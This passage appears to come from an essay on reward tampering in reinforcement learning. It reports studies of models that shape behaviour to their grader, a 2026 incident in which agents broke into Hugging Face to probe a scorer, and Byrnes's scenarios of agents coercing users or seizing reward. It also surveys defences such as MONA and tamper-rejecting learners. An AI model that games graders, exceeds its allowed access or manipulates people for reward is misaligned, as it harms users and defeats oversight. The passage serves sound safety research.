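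These figures are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend on its grader. Programming style is especially informative because either style completes the task, so a model that cared only about the task would have no reason to follow the grader. But the study doesn't meet Turner's standard. The late version of o3 broke its promise in order to finish the task, so it didn't give up the task for reward, and nobody offered it control of the signal. The method also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining.

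The effect also appears in models other than o3. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The researchers also cite Anthropic's work on newer models, which found unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it score well.

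An incident in July 2026 suggests that this interest also arises outside experiments designed to look for it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The incident doesn't show whether reward was their final goal, because an agent might study its scorer only because it is determined to pass.

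### The return of rewards from the world

While these experiments were beginning to show how training by reward can go wrong, David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed relying on it more. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that future agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience instead of from human writing. Silver had worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Sutton had long defended reward as a complete account of goals.

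They propose to base reward on measurements of the world, such as exam results, profits or a person's heart rate. A neural network would select and combine these signals to suit the user. An agent helping someone get fit, for example, might earn reward based on the person's heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user became dissatisfied, their feedback would adjust the network, so a small amount of human judgment could guide a great deal of learning.

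Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, replied that a powerful agent could satisfy the fitness measure by forcing its user to exercise. User feedback doesn't remove the problem, because the agent can also get better feedback by coercing or altering the user. Byrnes argued that a clever way of choosing among the available combinations of signals won't help if every combination would lead a capable agent to do something terrible. He noted that researchers had known of these flaws since 2011, citing Dewey.

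Silver had given a partial answer in an interview. He said that if an agent whose overall goal was human well-being began covering the world with paperclips, people would show distress and the agent would change course. This is close to Hibbard's 2004 proposal, and under either, an agent could fake the signs of well-being. Silver did not claim to have the answers and said that much research remained. Byrnes accepted that engineers can correct such failures in today's systems by adjusting the reward and trying again, but he expected this to stop working once an agent could foresee the correction and plan around it.

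Byrnes's argument holds even if Turner is right. He thinks a trained agent will usually want whatever noticeable event came just before its reward. If a big red button delivers the reward, the agent may want someone to press the button but not care about the wire behind it. It would object to short-circuiting the wire, because that would change what it wanted, but it would still have a reason to seize the button. Turner's trash-collecting AI is safer only because the event it learned to value was the one its trainer cared about. In Silver and Sutton's plan, the corresponding events are exam results, heart rates and expressions of satisfaction, all of which a capable agent could produce in ways nobody wanted.

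That argument is about agents that don't exist yet, and no experiment here tests it directly. Byrnes admits that he has no reward function to replace theirs.

### Agents built to leave their reward alone

Researchers have tested a few ways to remove the advantage of tampering. In 2025 a group at DeepMind introduced MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive much later, while MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be in the long run. If an agent spends 100 steps preparing to seize its reward channel, those steps get no credit for the rewards it later seizes, and an overseer who sees no point in them won't approve them.

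The group tried MONA on language models and in a grid game that represents tampering with a sensor, and found that it could prevent such multi-step schemes. MONA doesn't protect against tampering that increases reward in a single step, and it gives up good long-term plans whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. Byrnes considers this loss too great for the most capable systems, though the DeepMind group regards plans that people can't understand as a danger to avoid.

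Opryshko and colleagues tested something closer to the remedies of Dewey, Hibbard and Everitt. Their agent learns two estimates from experience: a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function, which predicts the total reward still to come. When it has a new experience with a surprising reward, it doesn't learn from it immediately. It first trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without, and uses its present estimates to score how each copy would behave:

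$$\text{accept the experience if}\quad \hat J(\pi^{+})\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi^{0})$$

Here π⁺ is the behavior of the copy that learned from the new experience, π⁰ is the behavior of the other copy, and *Ĵ* is the current estimate of how good each behavior is.

One of their tests is a version of Everitt and Hutter's game with rocks and diamonds, in which a switch makes each rock appear to give a reward of 10 per step instead of −1. The agent first learns in a safe version without the switch. When it later receives a reward of 10 for a rock, it predicts that learning from the experience would make it collect rocks. Its current reward model still rates rocks as bad, so it discards the experience.

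The researchers tested this in four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. The ordinary learning algorithms exploited the false rewards. The new agents did about as well at the intended tasks as agents trained on the true reward, and on the robot tasks they improved well beyond what they had learned at the start. The protection depends on the accuracy of the agent's current estimates. If an estimate of total performance can be wrong by 5 points, the agent is certain to reject an experience only if accepting it would reduce total performance by more than 10 points. The agent also needs some initial experience free of tampering, because otherwise it could not tell false rewards from real ones.

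This is good evidence that an agent can learn while judging changes to itself by its current standards, but much weaker evidence for Hibbard's remedy, because most of the tests used the environment's true rules to score behavior. In the tomato game, the researchers supplied a model that stayed accurate despite the bucket. Hibbard's agent has to learn such a model and then identify which parts of it represent the real tomatoes.

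None of these experiments trains an agent on a reward computed from the state of its own learned world model. Many existing agents plan with a learned model that predicts reward, but their designers train the prediction to match whatever reward arrives, so the agent treats a tampered reward as success. A direct test could use the same tomato game. The agent would have to learn from its own visits to the bucket that the tomatoes stay dry while they look watered, and its reward program would have to compute reward from the dryness in the model instead of from the picture. If the agent kept watering as its planning improved, this would be the first experiment described here to provide a trained counterpart to Hibbard's two hand-worked examples.
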